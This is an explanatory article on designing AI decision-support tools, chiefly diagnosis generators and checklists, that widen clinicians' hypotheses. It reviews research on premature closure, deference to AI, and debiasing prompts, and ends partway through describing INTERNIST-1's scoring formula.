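# Designing AI to expand human hypotheses rather than replace human judgment

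## What it means for AI to widen a person's hypotheses

A decision support system is a computer program that helps a person reach a judgment, such as which disease explains a patient's symptoms or which fault explains a machine's failure. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI), usually to work out one answer that the person accepts or rejects. An AI widens the person's hypotheses when it instead offers possibilities the person had not thought of, or evidence that bears on them, and leaves the choice to the person.

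Medicine has the longest experience with using AI to widen a person's hypotheses. Programs that list possible diagnoses have existed for decades, and researchers have tested them and several rival designs in trials. Most of the vocabulary also comes from medicine, so it helps to know how doctors get from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Doctors form one or a few guesses early in an encounter, before they have all the facts. They then look for information that would confirm or refute those guesses, refine them, and test again. Psychologists call this the hypothetico-deductive method. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* traces the description to the 1970s, when researchers watched doctors and students think aloud while examining simulated patients. *Transforming clinical reasoning* likens the method to Bayesian updating,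 in which each new piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis, but adds that clinicians seldom calculate the probabilities.

This loop has two steps, and either can fail without the other. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* calls the first hypothesis generation, which is mostly fast pattern-matching against diseases the doctor knows, and the second hypothesis evaluation, which is the slower work of comparing the possible diseases. The doctor can only compare diseases that came up in the first step.

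*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 50-year-old man who comes to the emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain. The doctor sensibly thinks first of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes a heart attack. The same pain can also come from an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, or from a blood clot in the lung. If the doctor has all three in mind, she knows where to look next when the heart turns out to be fine. But if she thought only of a heart attack, she can read every cardiac test perfectly and still have no reason to look for a torn aorta.

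A *differential diagnosis* is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. A textbook's differential for chest pain is long, but a doctor's *considered set*, the hypotheses she is weighing at a given moment, is much shorter. Harada and colleagues put it at around three diagnoses in daily practice. One reason, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), is that working memory holds about four chunks of information, which limits how many rival hypotheses a clinician can weigh under time pressure. A tool that suggests ten more may therefore displace some hypotheses from the considered set as it adds others.

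*Premature closure* means accepting a hypothesis and ceasing to consider others before the evidence justifies it, as when the doctor settles on a heart attack and stops looking even though the tests are equivocal. *Anchoring* is the influence of the first answer seen or given on later judgments. *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists the two as a single entry in its catalogue of biases, and in practice they often occur together. They differ in that an anchored doctor may still consider the aorta but give it too little weight, while a doctor who has closed prematurely has stopped considering it.

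*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* disputes that premature closure is a bias at all. It argues that closure follows from the confidence a doctor places in an early hypothesis, and that the error comes from the misleading information that produced that hypothesis. It also identifies lack of knowledge as a source of vulnerability. The dispute affects what kind of *debiasing* (any instruction, training or tool meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment) could work. If doctors merely stop too soon, a reminder to keep looking might be enough, but it wouldn't help a doctor who never learned how a dissection presents.

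### Four ways an AI can take part

The simplest way for an AI to help the doctor with the chest-pain patient is to recommend one answer, such as "acute coronary syndrome", perhaps with reasons. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this *recommendation-driven support* and compares it to a friend named Bluster, who always tells you what he thinks is right and then why. Miller objects mainly to the reasons, which support the recommended answer and count against the others. A doctor who suspects a problem with the aorta therefore learns why the AI did not choose that diagnosis but never hears the best case for it. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls this pattern "recommend and defend".

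The AI can instead list candidates. A *diagnosis generator*, software that takes a patient's findings and returns a list of possible diagnoses, is the clearest example of a tool for widening hypotheses. The heart attack, the dissection and the lung clot would all appear, along with several less alarming conditions. Harada and colleagues acknowledge that the correct diagnosis is often not at the top. A doctor who seriously considers only about three of twenty entries may pass over it, and the list may not contain it at all. A ranked list can also become a single recommendation if the doctor reads only the first line.

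A different approach, called *hypothesis-driven support*, is to give evidence for and against hypotheses that the person names, without recommending anything. The doctor proposes a dissection, and the AI lists which of the patient's findings fit and which do not. Miller compares this to a friend named Prudence, who asks what you are proposing and tells you the evidence for and against it. He also sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. When a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and location on the back support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

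In its pure form, this design fails when nobody names the dissection, because the AI then never comments on it. Miller's sketch avoids this problem by combining evidence with a list. The screen highlights three likely skin conditions out of seven possible ones, without saying which is most likely, and the doctor explores them as she pleases.

Finally, the AI can criticise the person's own answer. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes *critiquing* systems for drug prescriptions, which run in the background, require little or nothing from the physician, and comment only when a prescription looks inadequate by the standards of current medical knowledge. Miller suggests a similar system for diagnosis, in which the doctor selects her answer first and the AI steps in if it disagrees strongly enough, showing her the diagnoses it rates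 most likely. A critique widens her hypotheses only if it includes an alternative like this. For example, "The pain is atypical for a heart attack" is only an objection until the AI adds "consider a dissection".

Other researchers divide the field differently. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses three roles: Recommender, Analyzer and Devil's Advocate. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) contrasts an AI that makes direct suggestions with one that comments on the user's reasoning and extends it, offering both criticism and new ideas. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, and distinguished 17 patterns. Real products mix these approaches freely, and the important questions when examining one are who produces the hypotheses and who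 commits to an answer.

Miller would still use Bluster's recommendations for low-stakes or hurried decisions, and he concedes two weaknesses in his own proposal. Prudence makes people do more work, which they prefer to avoid. And if people ignore an AI's recommendations and explanations, it is not obvious why they would consider its evidence.

### Reliance and deference

*Reliance* means using an AI's output in a decision, whether or not the output is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish it from trust. Trust is an attitude that people can be asked about, while reliance is observable behaviour. A person may rely on a system she does not much trust because she has nothing better. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell correct advice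 from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

By that last definition, from Raees and Papangelis, a doctor who accepts every output of a very accurate system is not relying on it appropriately, even though her results are excellent. She is only complying, and she will comply just as readily when the system is wrong.

She is showing *deference*, which means adopting an AI's suggestion without weighing it against the case. Philosophers have a serious argument for deference, so it shouldn't be dismissed as laziness. Lange (2025) sets out this argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI* as "AI Preemptionism", the view that the output of a reliably superior system should replace your own reasons for a belief. If the system's record is better than yours, adding your own evidence can only lower the accuracy of the result towards your own.

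Lange rejects this view. A system with a superb record may still lack information the user has. Perhaps the man with chest pain mentioned a relative who died of a torn aorta, and nobody entered it. Users of an impressive system tend to assume that it has already taken such things into account. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own is left with none. Lange would have her treat the output as a weighty reason alongside her own and follow it unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of systematic bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange calls this policy a form of deference too, but "justified reliance" is a better name, because the policy requires the weighing that deference in the strict sense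 leaves out.

Justified reliance differs from deference in that the doctor checks the AI's advice, though a doctor who checks may agree with the AI just as often as one who doesn't. An auditor who sees only final answers therefore cannot tell the two apart while the AI is right. Sánchez cites a practical test from Sokol, who writes on professional ethics: can the clinician justify accepting or rejecting the advice on some ground other than that the system produced it?

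Deference is less obvious when an AI gives a doctor a list of ten diagnoses instead of one. She can take the top entry, or she can choose carefully among the ten without asking whether the right diagnosis is missing. Harada and colleagues note that physicians sometimes do not generate diagnoses beyond those on the list.

*Automation bias* is the general tendency to over-rely on automated output. For tools that offer diagnoses, Harada and colleagues distinguish two errors. A *commission error* is accepting an incorrect suggestion. An *omission error* is failing to accept a correct one, as when a patient has a dissection and the doctor dismisses that diagnosis even though it was on the tool's list.

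In the wider literature, "omission error" also has an older, almost opposite meaning. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which a person commits an omission error by failing to notice a problem that the automated aid did not detect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* still uses the term this way. Mosier's error is one of relying on the aid too much, because the person assumes that no warning means no problem, whereas Harada and colleagues describe an error of relying on it too little. Their meaning is the relevant one for a tool whose purpose is to make suggestions.

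### Two chances, multiplied

A doctor gives the correct answer only if the right hypothesis gets into her considered set and she then chooses it. So

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{in the set}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{in the set}).$$

Here, a person's considered set means the hypotheses she has in mind when she decides. If a scan for a lung clot happens to show a torn aorta, the tear is now part of that set.

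A hypothetical example shows why the split is useful. Working alone, a doctor considers the right diagnosis in 70% of cases and, when she considers it, chooses it 90% of the time, so she is correct in 63% of cases (0.70 × 0.90). Suppose a list of possible diagnoses raises the first figure to 85% but lowers the second to 75%. She is then correct in about 64% of cases (0.85 × 0.75), which is almost no gain. If the second figure had stayed at 90%, she would have been correct in about 77% of cases. If it had fallen below about 74%, the list would have made her less accurate than she was alone.

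Why would the second factor fall? One reason has nothing to do with deference, and it is easiest to see in the study of how shoppers choose, where the same split has a longer formal history. *Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?* (2015) gives the general version. A customer first forms a consideration set $\mathcal{C}_r$ and then chooses within it, so the probability of choosing product $j$ is a sum over all the sets she might form:

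$$P_j = \sum_r P_{\mathcal{C}_r} \, P_{j \mid \mathcal{C}_r}.$$

Sets without product $j$ contribute nothing, so the sum equals the two factors above multiplied together, with the second factor as an average over the sets that contain $j$. That average depends on what else is in those sets. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) uses the simplest model of choice within a set, in which the customer likes everything in it equally. Her chance of picking a given product is then one in three from a set of three and one in four from a set of four. Doctors presumably do better than chance, but they too have more ways to go wrong when there are more plausible diagnoses.

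The other reasons concern how the doctor uses the list, and here the averages can mislead. With the same invented numbers applied to 400 patients, the doctor working alone considers the right diagnosis in 280 and chooses it in 252. With the list, she considers it in 340 and chooses it in 255. If the list only adds to the diagnoses she considers, it supplied the right one for 60 patients in whom she would have missed it.

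She might have handled the original 280 as before and taken up the correct suggestion in only 3 of the 60, all but ignoring the list and making 57 omission errors. Or she might have taken up the correct suggestion in 48 of the 60 but made 45 commission errors, dropping the right answer for a wrong entry on the list in patients she would have diagnosed correctly alone. The total is again 255. She would need a reason to look at the list in the first case and protection from its wrong entries in the second.

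Anyone who builds, buys or audits such a tool therefore needs to know whether prompting for alternatives reduces missed hypotheses, and whether the person still judges or begins to defer to the list. Measuring the first factor can answer the first question. The second factor is 0.75 for both of these doctors, so it cannot show which of them is judging and which is deferring. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know what each would have answered without the list, or watch what each does when the list is wrong.

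## Finding out why hypotheses are missed and whether asking for alternatives helps

A tool that only prompts a doctor for alternatives may help if she stopped considering diagnoses too soon, but probably not if she lacks the knowledge to recognise the disease she missed. Anyone choosing a tool should therefore first find out which problem its users have, though this is hard to do.

### What goes wrong when doctors miss a diagnosis

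Much of the later literature relies on an analysis by Graber, Franklin and Gordon, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They gathered 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists, who specialise in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were injured, and 33 of those died. The researchers read the records and, where they could, interviewed the doctors.

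They judged that nobody was at fault in seven cases. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, almost six per case. System problems, such as poor communication or inefficient processes, contributed to 65 cases and thinking errors to 74, so 46 cases had both. The most common cause was premature closure. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) puts its share at around 3%.

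Taken at face value, this suggests that prompting for alternatives could help, because doctors usually have the right answer in memory and stop too soon. But Graber and his colleagues already knew that every diagnosis in their collection was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested how such knowledge affects reviewers. They gave 37 physicians eight written case workups and a list of biases to look for. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct, and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement never rising above 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

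Explaining a missed hypothesis as premature closure runs into the same difficulty. Colleagues admire a doctor who correctly names a hard diagnosis from two or three findings, but if she is wrong, they say she closed prematurely, even though she may have reasoned in exactly the same way. The label also doesn't explain why she settled on that hypothesis. She may not have ordered the scan that would have shown a torn aorta because she was thinking about the heart. The missing scan would then be a result of the wrong hypothesis, not its cause. To use the term fairly, an auditor would have to judge, without knowing how the case ended, whether the evidence justified stopping.

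Al Essa, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight by planting the misleading information themselves. In their experiment, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (April 2026), 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases (vignettes). Four had a distracting finding near the beginning, four had one near the end, and four had none. A distracting finding is a striking detail that suggests a disease the patient does not have. Different students saw the same vignette in different versions. The software showed the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens and timed each one.

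One vignette describes a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in his upper abdomen, which he blames on stress. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether the cancer is active. The researchers counted students who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" as misled by the distraction. The correct answer is cirrhosis of the liver. The man has drunk heavily, and the examining doctor finds spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, swollen ankles, shrunken testicles and a liver with an irregular surface.

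| Distracting finding | Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of answers matching the distraction | Reading time (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |
| Early | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |

A distracting finding significantly lowered accuracy whether it came early or late, and the difference between the two placements could be due to chance. Only an early distracting finding significantly shortened reading time, by about 11 seconds on a 200-word case. Students also read the physical examination faster, at 0.410 seconds per word instead of 0.486, and in the lawyer's case that section contains the irregular liver. If they had been undecided between two diagnoses, they should have read more slowly.

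Al Essa and colleagues concede that shorter reading time does not prove premature closure. A student might read faster because she is only looking to confirm her first idea, which is confirmation bias. The researchers also told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible without giving up accuracy, and said that the first impression is often correct. They acknowledge that these instructions could have amplified the effect, and the instructions do come close to telling students to settle on an answer early.

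The top row of the table shows that the students scored only 0.27 even with nothing to mislead them, so distraction doesn't explain most of their misses. They were preclinical students with an average age of 20, and the most likely explanation is lack of knowledge.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers have long disagreed about which of these explanations better fits qualified doctors. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, blame reasoning. They suggest that premature closure may come from an "unpacking failure", in which the clinician does not draw out enough information to see the full range of possible diagnoses. They cite several studies, including Graber's, in which knowledge deficits were not a significant source of error. But they also report that a large US government review of emergency departments listed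 inadequate knowledge among the causes of error, especially when the disease presented atypically.

*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) also defends teaching doctors about their biases. Yet it acknowledges that the steps of clinical reasoning usually pass quickly, that doctors rarely document them, and that even the doctor may be unaware of them. This raises doubts about the evidence for the bias view, much of which comes from records and interviews. A reviewer who questions a doctor weeks later is unlikely to find out how she reached her conclusion if she doesn't know herself.

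Norman, Schmidt, Mamede and their co-workers take the other side. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues accept the usual division between fast, automatic thinking and slow, analytical thinking, but argue that both depend on the doctor's knowledge and fail where it is lacking. One argument for this view is that experts rely on fast thinking more than novices do, so if its biases caused most errors, experts should make more errors than novices, which they generally don't.

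Mamede and colleagues tested the knowledge view on 62 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at a hospital in Rotterdam. They first showed each resident a few cases that were already diagnosed. The resident then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled a disease from the first batch but were a different disease. This tends to cause *availability bias*, in which a diagnosis seems likely because it comes easily to mind. Finally, the residents saw the name of each disease followed by 24 findings, one at a time, and had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to it. The researchers were interested in the discriminating findings, which separate a disease from others that look like it.

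On the four cases meant to mislead them, residents who knew these findings less well wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 times for those who knew them better, although the two groups had similar experience. Both groups spent slightly longer on the misleading cases than on the others, about 79 seconds compared with 76. Al Essa's students had sped up, so people don't always work faster when they are misled.

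Better-informed residents might also differ in other ways, so a second experiment assigned the knowledge at random. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) worked with 91 residents in eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour session, half practised on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and half on diseases that cause jaundice. For each case they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out the discriminating ones, and compared their tables with those of experts. A week later the researchers tried to mislead them. On the misleading cases, residents who had practised on the relevant diseases scored 0.40 and the others 0.24. When nothing had primed the residents towards a wrong answer, the practice made no significant difference.

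Bias did cause errors in these experiments. Seeing an earlier case misled residents, and how often it did so depended on what they knew. So it makes little sense to look for a single cause of all missed diagnoses. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians misdiagnosed 52 of 111 cases, and the leading cause varied by disease. It was inadequate knowledge for primary aldosteronism, a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, and premature closure for phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones.

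People sometimes miss a hypothesis they already know about. In *The fallacy of a single diagnosis*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2023) described a patient with symptoms of COVID-19 to health professionals and members of the public. Participants tended to overlook the likelihood of COVID-19 when the patient already had another diagnosis, such as a positive flu test. It is reasonable to consider COVID-19 somewhat less likely in that case, since flu would explain the cough, but a person can have both infections. Almost all participants must have known that COVID-19 existed, so a reminder could plausibly help.

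Seniority is a poor guide to which problem a doctor has. *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* tested 75 people, including 25 medical students and 25 residents, on vignettes that introduced inconsistent information halfway through. Level of training was not associated with accuracy, so a buyer cannot assume that a reminder will be enough for experienced staff and that only trainees need to be told the answers.

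### What a bare prompt can recover

A prompt with no medical content can only work on what the person already has in memory. Let $p$ be the chance that a doctor considers the right diagnosis unprompted. Among the cases she misses, let $k$ be the share in which she could have recalled it, and let $q$ be the chance that the prompt makes her do so. If the prompt does not push out anything she had already thought of, her new chance of considering the right diagnosis is

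$$p' = p + (1-p)\,k\,q.$$

The doctor in the earlier example considered the right diagnosis in 70% of cases. Suppose she could have recalled it in half of the rest, and that the prompt works in 60% of that half. She would then consider it in 79% of cases (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.6). Even a perfect prompt would raise this only to 85%, because in the other 15% she couldn't recall the diagnosis and someone or something else would have to supply it.

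A doctor can recall the name of a disease without knowing how to recognise it. Most doctors can probably name aortic dissection when asked what else causes sudden chest pain. But a doctor who doesn't know which findings distinguish it from a heart attack may list it and then cross it off. The prompt has raised the first factor in the earlier formula, the chance that the right answer is in her considered set, but her chance of choosing it from that set is low.

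An organisation can estimate $k$ before it buys anything. It could take cases its staff have missed, give them to colleagues who haven't seen them, and ask for a first answer and then for alternatives. If the right diagnosis is among the alternatives, prompting people for alternatives could help. If it isn't, a quick recognition test like the one in Rotterdam would show whether they know the disease.

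### Considering the opposite, or just an alternative

Psychologists had good results with bare prompts well before doctors tried them. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this situation usually find more fault with the study they dislike and become more convinced of their original view. Readers avoided this when they were told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not prevent it.

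People who explain why an outcome might happen then think it more likely. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that asking people to explain a second outcome as well reduced this bias, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first. Alternatives that seemed implausible had little effect.

Asking people for many alternatives can increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have predicted it. People who had to think of many ways the event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of only a few. Many alternatives are hard to produce, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that no good ones exist. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), Lambe,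 Hevey and Kelly worried that a doctor who struggles to list many alternative diagnoses might likewise become surer of her first idea.

Bare prompts should also be weaker in diagnosis than in these laboratory tasks. A reader of a study on deterrence knows at once what the opposite result would be, but a diagnosis such as a heart attack has no opposite. Croskerry and colleagues put the number of possible causes at about 25 for chest discomfort and about 300 for headache, and the doctor has to find the right one without being told which to consider.

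In medicine, "consider the opposite" has come to mean looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, published in April 2026, recommends this strategy for countering confirmation bias. For anchoring, it recommends that doctors name alternatives before committing to a first impression, and it describes the results so far as promising.

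### Trials with doctors and medical students

Telling people to take care is the simplest intervention, but it does very little. Ilgen, Bowen and colleagues, in *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment*, randomly assigned 393 clinicians, from students to experienced doctors, either to trust their first impressions or to search the case systematically. The two groups were about equally accurate. The systematic group had to think of further diagnoses but was not explicitly required to look for findings that supported them, which may be one reason the instructions didn't improve accuracy.

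Sherbino and colleagues had found that correct diagnoses tended to take less time than incorrect ones. This is evidence against the idea that errors come mostly from haste. It doesn't show that speed improves accuracy, since easy cases are both quicker and more likely to be diagnosed correctly.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a more specific tool, a checklist called SLOW. It prompts users to consider whether they are sure (S), what is lacking and what links the findings (L), the opposite (O), and the worst-case scenario (W), without naming any disease. Doctors and medical students worked through ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, and a randomly chosen half had to complete the checklist after every case.

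The SLOW group got an average of 2.8 cases right, against 3.1 in the control group. Of the 300 people who started the trial, only about 75 gave usable answers, fewer than half the 168 the researchers had wanted. The researchers had hoped for an improvement of ten percentage points, or one extra case in ten. Despite the small sample, the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 cases better, excludes a gain of that size, at least among the people who stayed to the end.

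SLOW didn't make people significantly slower either. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants just clicked through it, which is a risk for any on-screen prompt. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while working on the cases, most of them with the checklist. They liked it, and considering the opposite often led them to safer plans even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. People can evidently like a tool that doesn't make them more accurate, so evaluators shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys.

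Training people to recognise biases and apply a counter-strategy has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two trials. Sherbino taught such strategies to medical students and found no reduction in errors on computer-based cases. Jenkins taught mental health professionals about the errors that arise in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, and they made fewer of these errors on vignettes designed to test for them. Jenkins's trainees were qualified and worked on a single condition, so they may have had more knowledge that the training could help them use.

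#### Guided reflection

A more demanding method, *guided reflection*, requires the doctor to go back to the evidence. She writes down her first diagnosis and the findings for and against it, names some alternatives, lists the findings for and against each, and then ranks all the diagnoses. She still has to think of the alternatives herself. Lambe and colleagues tested the method on 186 medical students, who each diagnosed four cases. One group gave only a first impression, a second had to name two alternatives, and a third had to name six.

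Both factors affected the results. Students who gave only a first impression were correct in 47% of cases. Those who had to name two alternatives wrote down the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, and those who had to name six did so in 72%. But their final answers were correct in only 42% and 41% of cases, which is not significantly different from 47%. When these students had written down the right diagnosis, they chose it only about 60% of the time.

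Part of the jump from 47% to 70% is an artefact, because students in the first group could write only one answer. Nobody knows what else they had considered, and several guesses are more likely than one to include the right diagnosis. The failure to choose the right diagnosis is harder to explain away. Students kept their first answer in 83% of cases. Of the 70 changes the researchers tabulated, 30 were from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that these students improved their answers by changing them.

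Asking students for six alternatives gained almost nothing over asking for two, mainly because they came up with only three on average. The backfire that Lambe and colleagues had feared did not appear. Confidence changed little in both groups, and by about the same amount. A designer who wants a bare prompt might as well ask for two.

Earlier experiments with reflection had gone better. In 2010 Mamede, van Gog and colleagues used similar-looking cases to lead residents into errors, then had them revisit those cases using structured reflection, which improved their accuracy. Another experiment by Mamede's group found that reflection helped residents with complex cases but not simple ones, and medical students with simple cases but not complex ones. This is roughly what we would expect if reflection helps people use knowledge they already have. Residents can diagnose simple cases without it,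 and students don't know enough about complex cases for it to help. Lambe's students, who got fewer than half the cases right at first, may also have known too little to benefit.

In all of these experiments, somebody told the participants when to reflect, but a doctor on a ward has to notice for herself that something may be wrong. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) had residents diagnose cases quickly and then choose which ones to revisit. The residents tended to revisit the cases they had got wrong, so they had some sense of which diagnoses were mistaken. But about half the diagnoses were wrong, and the residents changed only 8% of the wrong ones. Software could prompt doctors to reflect on every case so that they wouldn't have to notice, but many of the prompts would be about cases that were never in doubt.

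#### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of this research disagree, partly because they measure success differently. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes the evidence as mixed but tending to favour bias training "over a variety of outcome measures", which can include whether trainees can define a bias or feel that they learned something. By contrast, *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a narrative review from September 2026, concludes that many current interventions have little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy or error.

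There are exceptions. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a quasi-experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases did significantly better on five cases with biases built in. The students were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A 2025 systematic review, *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, screened 20,520 papers and called debiasing in surgical training essential. But it based that conclusion on the harm that biases do, and the studies reported their results too differently for the reviewers to pool them. Nursing has even less evidence on debiasing. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, published in November 2026, found that only five of 77 studies of bias in nursing had tested any intervention.

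For tool builders, the most useful comparison is between prompts that suggest specific hypotheses and prompts that only ask people to reflect on their thinking. One experiment gave some participants a checklist of questions about their own thinking and others a checklist of possible diagnoses. The checklist of diagnoses improved accuracy, but the questions had no significant benefit.

### Competing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

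Intelligence analysts, who have to interpret incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, can also settle on one explanation early. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, set out a remedy called *analysis of competing hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

The analyst first lists all the reasonable hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who see things differently. She then makes a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis does not help her choose between them, just as a fast pulse does not help a doctor choose between a heart attack, a dissection and a lung clot. The analyst sets such items aside and tries to disprove hypotheses. She ranks highest the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence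 for it. Before reporting, she checks how far her conclusion depends on one or two items that might be wrong.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is a much fuller procedure than "consider the opposite", and intelligence agencies taught it for years with little evidence that it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or to work as they pleased. Those who used it did not follow all the steps, despite being trained in it. The study found mixed evidence that the procedure reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

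*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared how accurately analysts judged probabilities with and without Heuer's method. Analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, given how common the tribes were and how often their members had certain characteristics. The correct probabilities could be calculated from this information, so the researchers could measure the analysts' errors exactly. Analysts who used Heuer's method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who hadn't been trained in it.

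Simple arithmetic helped far more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61%. However, the task gave analysts the four hypotheses, so it tested how well Heuer's table helps people weigh hypotheses but not how well it helps them think of new ones.

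## Supplying candidates from checklists and diagnosis generators

A doctor who can't recall a disease, even when prompted, needs someone or something to name it. The cheapest way to do this is to print a list of diseases on a card.

Researchers at the University of Iowa tested diagnostic checklists between 2010 and 2013 with 14 physicians and 100 patients. There was a card for each of 63 symptoms, such as chest pain or dizziness. Each card listed an average of 22 possible diagnoses, starting with those most common in primary care. An asterisk marked diagnoses that doctors often miss, and an ace of spades marked those that are dangerous to miss. A randomly chosen half of the physicians worked as usual. The others examined the patient, gave their diagnosis, and then read the card aloud, usually in front of the patient. This took about 80 seconds.

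Reading the card lengthened the physicians' lists from an average of 4.3 diagnoses to 6.5. A month later, the researchers checked each diagnosis against the patient's records or phoned the patient.

| Setting | Error rate with checklist | Error rate with usual care | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings | 11.2% | 17.8% | 0.46 |
| Emergency department | 19.1% | 45.0% | 0.04 |
| Same-day clinic | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0.77 |

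The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The emergency department result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares three physicians with two and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

Reading the cards also can't explain a difference that large. Among the 53 patients in the checklist group, reading them led to only one corrected diagnosis. The physician had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, then read the card and blamed two of the patient's medicines instead. The swelling went away when the patient stopped taking them. No physician gave up a correct diagnosis after reading a card. If the checklist helped more than this, it probably did so before anyone read it. Before reading the card, physicians in the checklist group already had 4.3 diagnoses in mind, compared with 3.4 in the usual-care group, perhaps because they knew they would be using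 it.

### How a program turns findings into a list

A checklist card for chest pain lists the same diagnoses for a teenager and a 70-year-old smoker, while a diagnosis generator tries to fit the list to the patient. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed one of the earliest generators, INTERNIST-1, in the 1970s to cover all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes its scoring, which is simple enough to do by hand.

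The program holds a profile of each of about 500 diseases, listing the findings that can occur in it. Each finding in a profile is rated for *evoking strength*, which is how strongly it suggests the disease, and *frequency*, which is how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also has an *import* rating, which is the same for every disease and reflects how important it is to explain the finding. The builders set these ratings by judgment after reading the literature, because few exact figures were available.

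The user enters findings that the patient has and findings that the patient lacks. The program then retrieves every disease that could explain at least one of the findings present, converts the ratings into points, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{explained}} E \;-\; \sum_{\text{expected but absent}} F \;-\; \sum_{\text{unexplained}} I \;+\; B.$$

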